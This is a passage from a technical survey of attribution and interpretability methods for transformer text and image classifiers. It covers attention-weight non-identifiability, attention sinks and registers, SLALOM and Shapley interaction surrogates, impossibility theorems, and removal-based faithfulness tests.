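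Interventions show the same movement more directly. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) used prompts in which the answer depends on a starting month. Changing the vector at the month's position had the largest effect in early layers, but in roughly the last third of the layers, changing the vector at the last token mattered most. By then, the information needed for the answer had largely left the month's position, so a score computed there in a late layer would be a poor measure of how much the month mattered.

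None of these three studies repeats the word-share measurement from BERT, so its percentages can't be assumed to hold for current models. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) offers a measure that would suit a fine-tuned classifier. It zeroes one token's value vector in a layer, leaves everything else about that token unchanged, and records how much another position's output changes. Unlike attention weights, the measure covers the whole layer, including the feed-forward part.

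### Whether the attention weights could have been different

Attention weights don't reliably show which words a position drew on. Late layers attend to vectors that already mix information from several words, and Brunner and colleagues proved that different attention weights can sometimes produce the same head output.

Suppose a head reads the values 2, 1 and 0 from three words and writes a single number. With weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the output is 1.0, of which the first word contributes 0.6 and the second 0.4. With weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the output is still 1.0, but the first word contributes 0.2 and the second 0.8.

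The general proof counts dimensions. In a text of $n$ tokens, each source position $j$ offers the head a vector $t_j=x_jW_VW_O$. All of these vectors pass through the head's value space, which has $d_v$ dimensions, so at most $d_v$ of them can be linearly independent. When $n$ exceeds $d_v$, there are changes $\delta_j$ to the weights, not all zero, that leave the output as it was. The new weights must also add up to one, which gives two conditions:

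$$\sum_j \delta_j\,t_j=0,\qquad \sum_j\delta_j=0.$$

At least $n-d_v-1$ independent solutions remain. Softmax weights are always positive, so one can shrink any solution until adding it to the weights makes none of them negative. The new weights are valid and give exactly the same output. In the three-word example, $n-d_v-1=1$, and the weights change by −0.2, +0.4 and −0.2. BERT's heads have 64 dimensions, so alternative weights exist for every text of 66 tokens or more.

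Brunner and colleagues therefore propose effective attention, which removes the part of the weights that cancels out in the output. For texts shorter than 64 tokens it equals ordinary attention, and the two correlate less as texts get longer. In BERT's middle layers, the heads give a lot of attention to SEP, the token that marks the end of a sentence, but this peak disappears in effective attention. Effective weights can be negative and needn't add up to one, which makes them harder to interpret as shares of a total.

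The proof covers only the step from weights to output. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, pointed out that a head must also be able to produce the alternative weights from its queries and keys. The table of attention scores is a product of queries and keys with $d_k$ dimensions, so its rank can't exceed $d_k$, which is also usually 64. Arbitrary alternative weights may need scores of a much higher rank.

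Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this on a one-layer sentiment classifier, using film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens. For each review they built 1,000 sets of alternative weights that met all the conditions in the earlier proof. Every set required scores of a higher rank than the head could produce. This makes real alternatives look rarer than the proof suggests, but a random sample can't rule them out. They also proved that alternatives exist within the rank limit without the softmax, and they still consider ordinary attention weights prone to being non-unique.

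Their remedy is to shrink the keys or widen the values. On TREC, reducing the key size from 64 to 1 raised accuracy from 78.6% to 83.6%. With keys of size 64, widening the values to 512 dimensions raised accuracy to 80.9%. These were small classifiers trained from scratch, so the results don't show that a pretrained model could perform well with such small keys.

This dispute matters less for attribution, because a forward pass computes one particular set of weights and DFA uses that set. The proof concerns someone who sees only the output and tries to recover the weights from it. It does justify distrust of large weights in long documents, because some of that attention may cancel out, but the problem doesn't arise for an eight-token question.

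### Positions that collect information

Some positions hold far more information about the rest of the input than about their own token. The CLS position is designed to do this, but trained models also use ordinary positions this way, as GPT-2 did with "is" in the sentence about Dave.

In a table like the one above, a collecting position has a large row total and a column total near zero. If the question's final "?" had gathered information from "how" and "many" in earlier layers, its row might favour NUM by 2 even though a question mark has nothing to do with numbers. *LLM-Microscope* (2025), which studies how punctuation stores context, uses a test that can find such positions. It trains a copy of the language model to rebuild the preceding text from a single token's vectors, and a lower error means the token holds more of its context.

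Heavy attention is a poor sign of a collecting position, because many heads attend to a token even when they have nothing useful to move. Their attention weights must add up to one, so the attention has to go somewhere, often to the first token in language models. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) reports that this token's value vectors are unusually short, so attending there adds almost nothing and limits mixing. In a causal model, the first token can't summarize the text anyway, because it has no access to later words.

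Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues traced these attention sinks to the enormous length of the first token's vector in the middle layers. When they removed what the first feed-forward layer adds to that token in Llama 3 8B, the share of heads in the affected layers that attended heavily to the first token fell from 85–100% to zero. A sink contributes almost nothing to a class score, like the question mark in the DFA example. BERT's SEP peak seems to be a sink of this kind.

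Image classifiers provide the clearest evidence of accidental collecting positions. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) examined patches with unusually long vectors in a large image transformer. A simple classifier that labelled the whole image from one randomly chosen patch vector was much more accurate with these patches than with ordinary ones. The paper's explanation is that large models learn to recognise redundant patches, discard their local content and use them to store information about the whole image. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) notes that these patches tend to lie in areas such as plain backgrounds. A map of class scores by patch could therefore highlight empty sky as evidence for the class "dog".

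The 2023 remedy gave the model extra tokens, called registers, which it can use for storage and then discard. The 2025 paper found that a small set of neurons creates the long vectors, and used those neurons to move the storage into an extra token without retraining. The heat maps get cleaner, but there is now an extra step between the picture and the label. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) warns that the class token may then draw on the registers instead of the patches, which makes the evidence harder to locate. A complete attribution would have to trace each register's contribution back to the patches its information came from.

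Registers also differ in what they do. In *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026), a study of image generators, a classifier could recognise the image's class from some registers about 90% of the time, from others about 40% and from others only 2%. The registers with the longest vectors were the least informative, the opposite of the 2023 result for patches, so vector length alone doesn't show whether a position stores information or acts as a sink.

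### When several heads do one job

Mixing also happens across heads. One head may perform several unrelated functions, and one function may need several heads. Researchers call this attention superposition, by analogy with concepts that share neurons. It causes few problems for the table of positions and words, because each entry already adds up all the heads, but it can mislead an analyst who splits an entry by head and names each part. A function that five heads share equally shows up as five separate contributions, each of which may look too small to report.

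He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, tried to recover the underlying functions by training a replacement for each attention layer. Their replacement, Lorsa, has thousands of small heads that each write in a single direction, and only a few are active at any position. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, about 6,000 Lorsa heads replace a layer's original 12, and 64 are active at a time. An analyst can trace each Lorsa head's activation to source positions, as DFA does for a feature.

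He and colleagues then counted the original heads needed to account for 90% of each unit. About half of the units came mainly from one head, a quarter from two, an eighth from three and the rest from more. The paper's main text instead gives about 25% as the share spread over several heads, which doesn't match this breakdown. One unit, which predicts "you" after a phrase that preceded it earlier in the text, came almost equally from two heads in the same layer.

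Attention can divide a piece of information among several units. When Llama-3.1-8B processes "36+62=", three units carry the first number to the final position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. A source-word attribution would correctly trace each unit to "36", but no single unit represents that number.

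In automated tests, Lorsa's units were about as easy to interpret as SAE features. They did better in 6 of 24 comparisons, worse in 3 and tied in 15. However, the units aren't fully separate, since groups of 64 in Pythia share the same queries and keys. They share them because giving each unit its own small set made the replacement much less accurate. Many units also never activate.

*Progress on Attention* (Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues on Anthropic's interpretability team, 2025) describes a similar replacement, in which the team trained a wide attention layer with many simple heads to imitate a model's own. Some of the heads were interpretable, but the results stayed messy, and the team couldn't solve the training problems. They got further with multitoken transcoders, whose features move information using a learned combination of the original heads' attention patterns. When they restricted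 each feature to one head, the transcoder needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. The restricted features also attended more often between words with no apparent relation.

Jermyn and colleagues also found signs of sharing across layers. One autoencoder trained on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together needed roughly half as many active features as two separate ones. They present all of this as preliminary, and both comparisons have other possible explanations. A feature that can combine heads has more freedom to fit the data, and two layers may hold some of the same information because it stays in the residual stream.

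The strongest evidence comes from removing a function that heads share. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) splits the weights of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model into simple pieces, using a method that favours pieces that are unnecessary on most inputs. In the layer studied, every query and key piece spanned more than one head. Removing one particular query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing any other query piece had no visible effect on average attention.

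One head in that layer would usually be called a "previous-token head", but it puts only about 60% of its attention on the previous token. The same query piece also interacts with a key piece for punctuation, line breaks and some common linking words, so several heads, including this one, attend to earlier boundaries in the text. An analyst who labels this head "previous token" and credits it with everything it adds to a class score would misdescribe part of what it does and miss the other heads that do the same thing.

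## Why one additive score per word cannot predict the effect of an edit

Suppose a film-review classifier gives the two-word review "superb plot" a class contrast (positive minus negative) of 2.0. An attribution credits "superb" with +2.25 and "plot" with −0.25, which sum to 2.0. In a transformer, deleting "plot" might raise the contrast to 3.0, rather than the 2.25 a reader would probably infer from the scores, even though the attribution contains no error.

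An exact attribution guarantees only that its word scores add up correctly for the text it was computed on. Deleting a word changes the text, so the softmax redistributes attention among the remaining words. The original scores predict the new result only if the classifier behaves like an additive model, in which each word adds a fixed amount regardless of the other words.

### LIME and SHAP as additive models

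Two popular methods approximate the classifier with a simpler additive model, called a surrogate. They run the classifier on many edited copies of a text, then fit one number per word so that the sum for each copy is close to the classifier's output. Neither method needs access to the classifier's internals.

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) describes how LIME, introduced in 2016, scores words using altered copies of a text. For each copy, LIME randomly chooses how many of the text's distinct words to remove, then which ones, and replaces every occurrence of each with a placeholder token. It then fits a linear regression on which words are present, giving more weight to copies closer to the original, to produce the word scores.

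SHAP, from 2017, uses Shapley values from game theory. A word's score is the change in the model's output when the word is added, averaged over every order of adding the words. The scores add up to the difference between the output for the full text and a baseline. A text of $n$ words has $2^n$ subsets, so in practice SHAP relies on sampling.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) note in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* that both methods recover the classifier's coefficients if it is linear. That guarantee is of little use for transformers if they can't be additive.

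### The proof with one repeated word

An additive model of text has the form

$$F(t_1,\dots,t_n)=b+\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(t_i),$$

where the weight $w_i$ of a word may depend on its position. Leemann and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer without positional embeddings cannot compute such a function for all texts up to its maximum length. The only exceptions are functions that are constant or depend on the first word alone.

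The proof uses a text that repeats "perfect" $k$ times. Every copy has the same embedding, so every copy has the same attention score $s$ and the same value vector $v$. The head's output is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{e^{s}}{k\,e^{s}}\,v=v,$$

whatever $k$ is. The embedding at the scored position doesn't depend on $k$ either, and the rest of the network sees nothing else. So the transformer gives "perfect" and "perfect perfect perfect" the same score. An additive model has to add $w_j(\text{perfect})$ for the $j$-th copy, which changes the score unless that weight is zero.

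Extra heads don't help, because each returns its own unchanged average. Extra layers don't help either, because after the first layer every position holds the same vector at every text length, so the same argument applies to the second layer. In a causal model, position $i$ attends to only $i$ copies, but their average is still $v$.

The theorem is narrower than its wording suggests because it relies on comparing texts of different lengths. When the length is fixed, a head that attends equally to every position computes a plain average, which is additive. LIME keeps the length fixed by replacing removed words with a placeholder, so the theorem alone doesn't rule out a good additive fit to LIME's edited copies.

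Real classifiers also have positional embeddings, and BERT puts a CLS token before the text. With equal attention scores, CLS gets half the attention when the text is one copy of "perfect" and a third when it is two copies, so the head's output depends on the number of copies. Leemann and colleagues treat CLS as an ordinary token. This keeps the theorem true, but the theorem then also covers texts without CLS, which BERT never receives.

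For positional embeddings, they argue that a network would have to undo the softmax for exponentially many sequences, which a feed-forward layer of realistic size could not do. That seems too pessimistic, at least for a model with CLS. A head that attends equally to CLS and $n$ words can output two numbers, the sum of the word weights divided by $n+1$, and $1/(n+1)$. Their ratio is the additive score, and a feed-forward layer can approximate a ratio over a limited range without memorising any texts. A practical BERT could therefore come close to an additive function, so the more important question is whether trained models actually do.

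### What trained transformers do

Leemann and colleagues tested this on artificial reviews made from ten words. Each word had a fixed weight, such as +1.5 for "perfect" and −1.5 for "worst", and the sum of the weights set the odds of a positive label. They trained BERT, GPT-2 and DistilBERT (a smaller BERT), all with their usual positional embeddings. When "perfect" was repeated more times, the outputs of ordinary fully connected networks roughly followed the rising sum, while the transformers' outputs stayed almost constant, even with more layers.

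The scores of a four-layer BERT show the problem on a small scale:

| Input | Score |
|---|---|
| perfect | 2.5 |
| perfect perfect | 2.5 |
| worst | −2.6 |
| worst worst | −2.5 |
| worst perfect | 0.0 |

To match the first two rows, an additive model must give "perfect" a weight of zero in second position. It then predicts −2.6 for "worst perfect", but BERT outputs 0.0, about halfway between the scores of the two words.

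SHAP has the same problem. Each "perfect" should receive a score of 1.5, but SHAP's scores for BERT and GPT-2 were too high on short runs of the word and too low on long ones.

Runs of a single word are an extreme test, since the training texts were random mixtures averaging 15 words. On new texts like these, a linear surrogate for a one-layer BERT had a mean squared error of 0.26, which is a typical error of about 0.5. The true scores in this dataset have a standard deviation of about 2.4. For a twelve-layer BERT, the typical error was about 0.7. Additive scores are therefore inaccurate on normal text too, but much less so than on repeated words.

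### SLALOM: a value and an importance for each word

Leemann and colleagues propose a surrogate with two numbers per word, the Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model, or SLALOM:

$$F(t)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,v(t_i),\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(t_j)}}.$$

The value $v$ is the score a word would produce by itself, and the importance $s$ determines how much the word counts when other words are present.

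In the "superb plot" example, suppose "superb" has a value of +3 and "plot" a value of −1, with exponentiated importances of 3 and 1. The shares are 0.75 and 0.25, so the score is 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 1 = 2.0. Deleting "plot" raises the score to 3.0, and deleting "superb" lowers it to −1.0. Writing "superb" twice changes the shares to 6/7 and 1/7 and raises the score only to 2.43. Repeating the whole review leaves the score at 2.0.

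If the classifier follows this formula exactly, we can find the values and importances from a few runs. Running each word alone gives the values, 3 and −1. Running the pair gives 2, so the share of "superb" is (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 0.75. A vocabulary of $V$ words needs $2V-1$ runs. For the four-layer BERT above, values of 2.5 and −2.6 with equal importances predict −0.05 for "worst perfect", close to the actual 0.0.

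On the artificial reviews, SLALOM reduced the squared error from 0.26 to 0.07 for the one-layer BERT and from 0.45 to 0.19 for the twelve-layer one, but only from 0.20 to 0.17 for a one-layer GPT-2.

Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random tokens from real reviews and used each explanation to predict the change in score. SLALOM's squared error was up to 70% lower than that of LRP, the next-best method. LIME, SHAP and LRP performed about equally well. The comparison may favor SLALOM, because this version was fitted on copies with up to five tokens removed, which closely resemble the test inputs. LIME's standard sampling removes about half of the distinct words on average. An additive model fitted on equally small edits would have been a fairer comparison.

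SLALOM has no such lead when only the ranking of words matters. The table shows how far the predicted class's score falls as the top-ranked words are removed, averaged over BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2, and the time per explanation on a six-layer model. Each sampling method used 5,000 runs.

| Method | IMDb (higher is better) | Yelp (higher is better) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.868 | 0.854 | 11.56 |
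| SLALOM, fitted on small edits | 0.866 | 0.687 | 3.77 |
| SLALOM, fitted on word pairs | 0.852 | 0.801 | 2.03 |
| LRP | 0.850 | 0.788 | 0.02 |
| LIME | 0.731 | 0.663 | 3.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.172 | 0.247 | 0.02 |

SHAP, an additive method, ranks words at least as well as SLALOM, though it takes three to six times as long. The version of SLALOM that predicted small edits best does poorly on Yelp, where the test eventually removes far more words than were removed from the texts used to fit that version.

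The two numbers can still help find a classifier's weaknesses. In a BERT film-review classifier, SLALOM gave high importance and strongly negative values to words such as "anyway", "somehow", "probably" and "surprised". Four small changes to a positive review, including adding some of these words, made the classifier label it negative while barely changing the review's meaning.

### How bad is the error for a small edit?

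SLALOM's formula also shows when additive scores fail. For a word with share $\alpha$ and value $v$ in a text with score $F$, the difference between keeping and deleting it is

$$F-F_{\text{without}}=\frac{\alpha\,(v-F)}{1-\alpha}.$$

For "plot" this is 0.25 × (−1 − 2) / 0.75 = −1, so deleting the word raises the score by 1. With frozen attention, the word's contribution is $\alpha v$ = −0.25.

When $\alpha$ is small, the effect of a deletion is close to $\alpha(v-F)$. Because $F$ is the weighted average of the values, these approximations add up to zero, whereas the contributions $\alpha v$ add up to $F$. So unless $F$ is zero, no single list of scores can both add up to $F$ and predict the effect of every small deletion.

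A word can have a positive contribution and still lower the activation, as "world" did in the earlier example. Leemann and colleagues rank words by $v\,e^{s}$, which is proportional to $\alpha v$. They derive this score from the exact slope $\alpha(v-F)$ but drop the $-F$, so their ranking can be wrong in the same way.

Scoring each word by $\alpha(v-F)$ makes the effect of small edits easy to predict. If the deleted words have a total attention share of $A$, the true change is the sum of their scores times $1/(1-A)$. The sum alone is about 5% too small when the deleted words held 5% of the attention, and half the true change when they held 50%. This assumes that SLALOM describes the classifier, which is only roughly true of a deep model.

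The effect also depends on the kind of edit. Lopardo and colleagues showed that, for a one-layer attention classifier that reads CLS and long texts without repeated words, a word's LIME score is approximately proportional to its contribution with frozen attention, minus the contribution that the placeholder would make in its place. LIME therefore measures the effect of replacing the word with that placeholder, and a different placeholder can change the score. This result does not hold when many tokens are identical, as in the runs of "perfect".

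Some explanations don't need to predict the effect of edits. If a developer wants to know which head brought in misleading evidence, an exact split is enough, because the question is about the original forward pass. An author deciding which words to change needs to know how the model would score a different text. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) makes the same distinction between explaining a prediction and explaining the change from one input to another. Readers easily take a contribution of +2 to mean that the score would fall by 2 without the word, so an explanation that reports contributions should warn against this reading.

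### When words change each other's meaning

Competition for attention is only one reason word scores don't add up. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". LIME and SHAP give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", but masking "never" turns the prediction negative.

Suppose a sentence containing "never" and "fails" scores +2 as written, −1 with either word masked, and +1 with both masked. Unmasking "never" lowers the score by 2 if "fails" is masked and raises it by 3 if "fails" is visible, so the Shapley value of "never" is the average, +0.5. The same holds for "fails". Subtracting 0.5 from the full score predicts that masking "never" would leave a score of +1.5, but the actual score is −1.

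An interaction score adds a term for the pair. The sentence then starts from +1, each word contributes −2, and having both contributes another +5, which reproduces all four results. SLALOM can't reproduce them because its output is always an average of the words' values, and two negative values can't have a positive average.

The number of possible terms is a problem, since a text of 1,000 words has about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples. *TT-FSI* (2026) describes Faithful Shapley Interactions, which give the best approximation of a chosen order under Shapley's weighting. Computing them exactly requires running the model on every subset of words, which takes about a million runs for a 20-word sentence.

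SPEX avoids this by assuming that only a few interactions matter. It chooses its masks using an error-correcting code to identify the important combinations from their combined effects. With the published settings, this takes roughly 38,000 runs for 1,000 words, compared with the 5,000 that Leemann and colleagues allowed LIME and SHAP. A follow-up, *ProxySPEX* (2025), aims to reduce the number of runs.

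Kang and colleagues tested how well each surrogate predicts a model's output under 10,000 random masks per text. On long inputs, SPEX was up to 20% better than methods with one score per word. On film reviews classified by a fine-tuned DistilBERT, SPEX found the most influential words about as well as methods that consider only pairs, so higher-order terms may add little for sentiment. Because the random masks hide about half the text, they test predictions for large edits. Someone who wants to delete one word can run the classifier without it, so the extra runs that SPEX needs are harder to justify.

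*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu et al., 2023) proved that one additive score per feature must fail for some functions, whatever the model's architecture. Suppose a model outputs 1 if two words are both present and 0 otherwise. Deleting either word lowers the output by 1, so additive scores that match these single deletions predict a drop of 2 when both are deleted, but the actual drop is still 1. For certain functions of this type, the paper calculated the smallest total error any additive explanation could achieve, and this error grew exponentially with the number of features. The total covers every subset of features, and the number of subsets also grows exponentially, so the error on a typical edit need not grow that way. An explanation that scores groups of features can have zero error if the groups match the terms of the function.

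### General impossibility results

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) proves the broadest negative result, which covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline, and linear if its explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations. For moderately rich classes of models, such scores can be no better than random guessing for inferring how the model behaves near the input.

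Suppose a model has a single input, and its output is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input being explained. Completeness requires the score to be 1. The output may still be rising at that input, or it may have peaked at 2 after the baseline and now be falling. The score is the same in both cases, so it doesn't indicate whether a small increase in the input would raise or lower the output.

The theorem assumes inputs that vary continuously, and the experiments used tables and images. Deleting a word is different because the baseline can be the text without that word, so in a one-word text a complete score exactly equals the effect of the deletion. The theorem is more worrying for someone who sees a positive score and decides to use a stronger word. It also doesn't prove that every attribution fails. In the experiments, plain gradients and LIME sometimes did better than the complete and linear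 methods.

Later work has mostly reached similarly pessimistic conclusions. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it narrows the functions the model could be to a simpler set. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth, and gradients are uninformative about differentiable functions in general. Both become informative with an additional guarantee, such as a limit on tree depth or on how steep and curved the function is. A developer can also guarantee that the explanation holds for a whole neighbourhood of inputs. Their analysis concerns tabular data and explanations computed from outside the model. It doesn't transfer directly to attributions that reveal internal features, because these give the reader more information about the model.

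*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features carry overlapping information, no ranking can order every pair of them, be faithful to each model, and stay the same across equally accurate models. This is because two equally accurate models may rely on different features. The result matters to someone who retrains a classifier and expects the same explanation, but it doesn't prevent anyone from explaining one fixed model.

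Lopardo and colleagues show that, for their one-layer classifier, LIME and gradients depend on the final class weights, whereas attention weights do not. They conclude that such methods, despite their flaws, are more informative than attention weights.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of stating exactly what one wants to know about the model, then running it repeatedly on inputs chosen to answer that question. Testing a single proposed deletion on a text classifier takes only two runs.

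## Testing an explanation by changing the model or its input

Rerunning a classifier on an edited text tests a claim about that edit. A full explanation also includes claims about features, heads and the routes between them, which need other tests. A reviewer should start with the test that takes the least work, because an explanation that fails it isn't worth testing further.

### Do the parts add up?

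The test that takes the least compute is to check that the contributions, the reconstruction error and the biases add up to the class contrast. It needs no new runs, but a split can pass it without being faithful.

The size of the reconstruction error is more informative than the total. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) lists each autoencoder's error as a separate unit next to the named features. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, the errors accounted for 1–15% of the variance in the hidden vectors. Removing the residual stream errors severely disrupted the model on a grammar task, while removing the errors in the attention and feed-forward outputs did less damage. If an explanation based on sparse autoencoders doesn't list the error, the reviewer should ask for it before looking at any feature labels.

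### Removing the top words, or keeping only them

Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted class's probability when the top-ranked words are removed. Sufficiency is the fall when only those words remain. Both are averages over several shares $b$ of the text:

$$\text{comp}=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\big[p(x)-p(x\setminus r_b)\big],\qquad \text{suff}=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\big[p(x)-p(r_b)\big],$$

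where $r_b$ is the top $b$% of the words. A good ranking has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. (The second name is confusing, because a low score means that the top words are sufficient.)

Suppose a classifier gives the ten-word review "The plot drags but the acting is superb and moving" a 0.90 probability of being positive. With invented numbers, the scores for shares of 10%, 20% and 50% are:

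| Top words | Probability without them | Fall | Probability with only them | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| superb, moving | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| superb, moving, acting, but, is | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.93 | −0.03 |
| Average | | 0.47 | | −0.01 |

Removing "superb" alone does little because "moving" still supports the label. Sufficiency is slightly negative because keeping only the top words also removes "drags", which counted against the label.

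A method's comprehensiveness score depends on how the test treats words that oppose the prediction, such as "drags". Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, rank words by the absolute size of their scores. If a method correctly gave "drags" a large negative score, the word would be removed early, which would raise the probability and lower the method's comprehensiveness. For signed contributions, it is fairer to remove supporting and opposing words separately and check that the probability falls in the first case and rises in the second.

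Eggen and colleagues tested fine-tuned BERT classifiers, removing words by replacing them with BERT's mask token. Their own best method multiplies the attention from CLS to each word by the gradient of the class score, where that gradient is positive, and averages over layers and heads. Grad-SAM, an earlier method, combines attention and gradients for all pairs of tokens.

| Method | SST-2 comp. | SST-2 suff. | IMDb comp. | IMDb suff. | AG News comp. | AG News suff. |
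|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.070 | 0.279 | 0.039 | 0.302 | 0.020 | 0.296 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.152 | 0.191 | 0.115 | 0.229 | 0.086 | 0.201 |
| CLS attention × gradient | 0.227 | 0.153 | 0.236 | 0.208 | 0.144 | 0.170 |
| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.149 | 0.178 | 0.179 | 0.163 | 0.160 |

On IMDb, CLS attention does best on comprehensiveness and SHAP does best on sufficiency, so a paper that reports only one of these scores could find either method better. Interpreting the scores also requires a random ranking for comparison. A sufficiency of 0.2 is hard to judge without knowing that random words score about 0.3.

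### Broken sentences and the choice of replacement

Deleting "superb" and "moving" leaves "The plot drags but the acting is and", which no reviewer would write. The fall to 0.35 might mean that the classifier relied on those two words, or that it reacts oddly to broken text. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) raises this objection to removal tests and adds that a network with redundant pathways can make the same prediction even without an important word.

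Masking has the same weakness. During BERT's pretraining, mask tokens replaced only some of the 15% of tokens it had to predict, and fine-tuning on labelled texts normally includes none, so a review with half its words masked is unlike the inputs in either stage. Removing the same number of random words gives a rough control, though these are mostly words like "the" and "is", and removing them disrupts a sentence in a different way.

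The replacement can even reverse a ranking. In an invented example, a classifier scores the review "good fun" by averaging its word values, weighted by attention. "Good" has a value of +3 and gets 80% of the attention, while "fun" has a value of +4 and gets 20%, so the score is 3.2. The mask token has a value of 0 and gets as much attention as "fun".

| Word changed | Score after deletion | Score after masking |
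|---|---|---|
| good | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| fun | 3.0 | 2.4 |

With deletion, "fun" looks more important than "good", which even seems to count against the label. With masking, "good" is more important. Both results are correct for this classifier, but they measure the effects of different changes to the input. Replacing a word with a natural substitute, such as "superb" with "adequate", keeps the text readable, but it measures the difference between the two words rather than the effect of having no word there.

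### Recent comparisons on text classifiers

Papers that propose a new attribution method usually report a comparison in which it outperforms others. *Contrast-CAT* (Han, Lee and Lee, 2025) compares a text's activations with those of reference texts to which the classifier gives a very low probability for the class in question. It multiplies the difference by the gradient and by attention, then adds up the results over all layers to get one map for each of 30 reference texts. The method then deletes each map's top words one at a time, keeps only the maps whose deletions lower the probability by an unusually large amount, and averages them.

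The main evaluation also removes top-ranked words, so it favours a method that has already used a deletion test to choose its maps. On BERT-base, with between 10% and 90% of the words removed, Contrast-CAT scored 0.703 on Amazon reviews (best rival 0.560), 0.687 on Yelp (0.494), 0.654 on SST-2 (0.463) and 0.738 on IMDb (0.644). With randomly chosen reference texts, it scored between 0.433 and 0.634, about the same as the older method AttCAT. So the choice of references matters a great deal, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the lead comes from the deletion-test filter.

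Han and colleagues also measured how similarly a method ranks words when it explains two different classes, a check that other papers should include. Raw attention weights and attention rollout had a correlation of 1.00 on every dataset, so they gave the same ranking whichever class they were explaining. For Contrast-CAT, the correlation was below 0.05.

*PR-XAI* (Azarkhalili, Li and Libbrecht, ACL 2026) treats tokens at each layer as nodes in a graph and ranks them with PageRank, the algorithm Google developed for web pages. In the best version, PR-AG, the links are attention weights multiplied by their positive gradients. Masking the words PR-AG ranked highest in texts given to BERT-base classifiers produced the largest average fall in probability on four of five datasets, but the fall was only 0.006 to 0.009 larger than the best rival's. On the fifth, Yelp, it was 0.006 smaller than that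 of a version of LRP.

No part of PR-AG was fitted to the masking test, so its small lead is cleaner evidence than Contrast-CAT's large one. But that lead depends on the measure. When Azarkhalili and colleagues measured the SST-2 classifier's accuracy, masking SHAP's top words lowered it more than masking PR-AG's, to 52% compared with 58%.

The two papers tested several of the same methods on IMDb and got very different results:

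| Method | Fall in probability, 2025 comparison (words removed) | Fall in probability, 2026 comparison (words masked) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.335 | 0.329 |
| Attention rollout | 0.339 | 0.354 |
| CAT (activation × gradient) | 0.632 | 0.332 |
| AttCAT (CAT weighted by attention) | 0.644 | 0.371 |
| The paper's own method | 0.738 | 0.380 |

CAT is far ahead of rollout in one comparison and slightly behind it in the other. The replacement may explain part of this difference, but the comparisons also used different samples, with 2,000 reviews in one and 5,000 in the other, and perhaps different fine-tuned models. Scores from different papers therefore can't be ranked together.

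Two other recent methods measure agreement with people instead. Mihaila trained a small network, ExpNet, to predict which words people would mark as justifying a label. Its input is the attention from CLS to each word and from each word to CLS in BERT's last layer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked the words in the training data for sentiment and grammar, while human annotators marked the test texts. Each experiment trained ExpNet on two tasks and tested it on a third.

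| Overlap with human markings (F1) | SST-2, sentiment | CoLA, grammar | HateXplain, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |
| Best established method | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| Random words | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |

The test favours a method trained on such markings, and its rivals were not trained on them. On CoLA, marking random words scored higher than all the established methods, which scored between 0.32 and 0.36. This suggests a problem with the comparison. The established methods had to mark 15 tokens per sentence, while ExpNet could choose how many to mark.

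Agreement with people is also the wrong test of faithfulness. If a film classifier relied on the word "Netflix", a faithful explanation would highlight "Netflix" and score badly on agreement. Mihaila considers agreement with people the more principled standard for high-stakes uses, and that agreement measures whether an explanation looks sensible to a reader. But finding out what the classifier relied on requires a removal test as well, which the ExpNet comparison lacks. ExpNet doesn't use the class weights or any gradients, so it can't separate evidence for one label from evidence for another.

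Context-aware layer-wise integrated gradients (CA-LIG), from Mersha and Kalita (2026), in *Explainable AI*, has a similar gap because its removal tests used only images. The method computes integrated gradients at every layer and combines them with the gradients of the attention weights. On film reviews, its top words overlapped with human markings more than the compared methods' top words did. In the image tests, deleting the top patches left an average confidence of 0.215, compared with 0.237 for the next-best method (lower is better), and adding them to a blurred picture gave 0.617 compared with 0.567 (higher is better). These results support the method for pictures of cats and dogs, but they provide little evidence about how faithfully it explains a text classifier.

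### Removing or changing a feature

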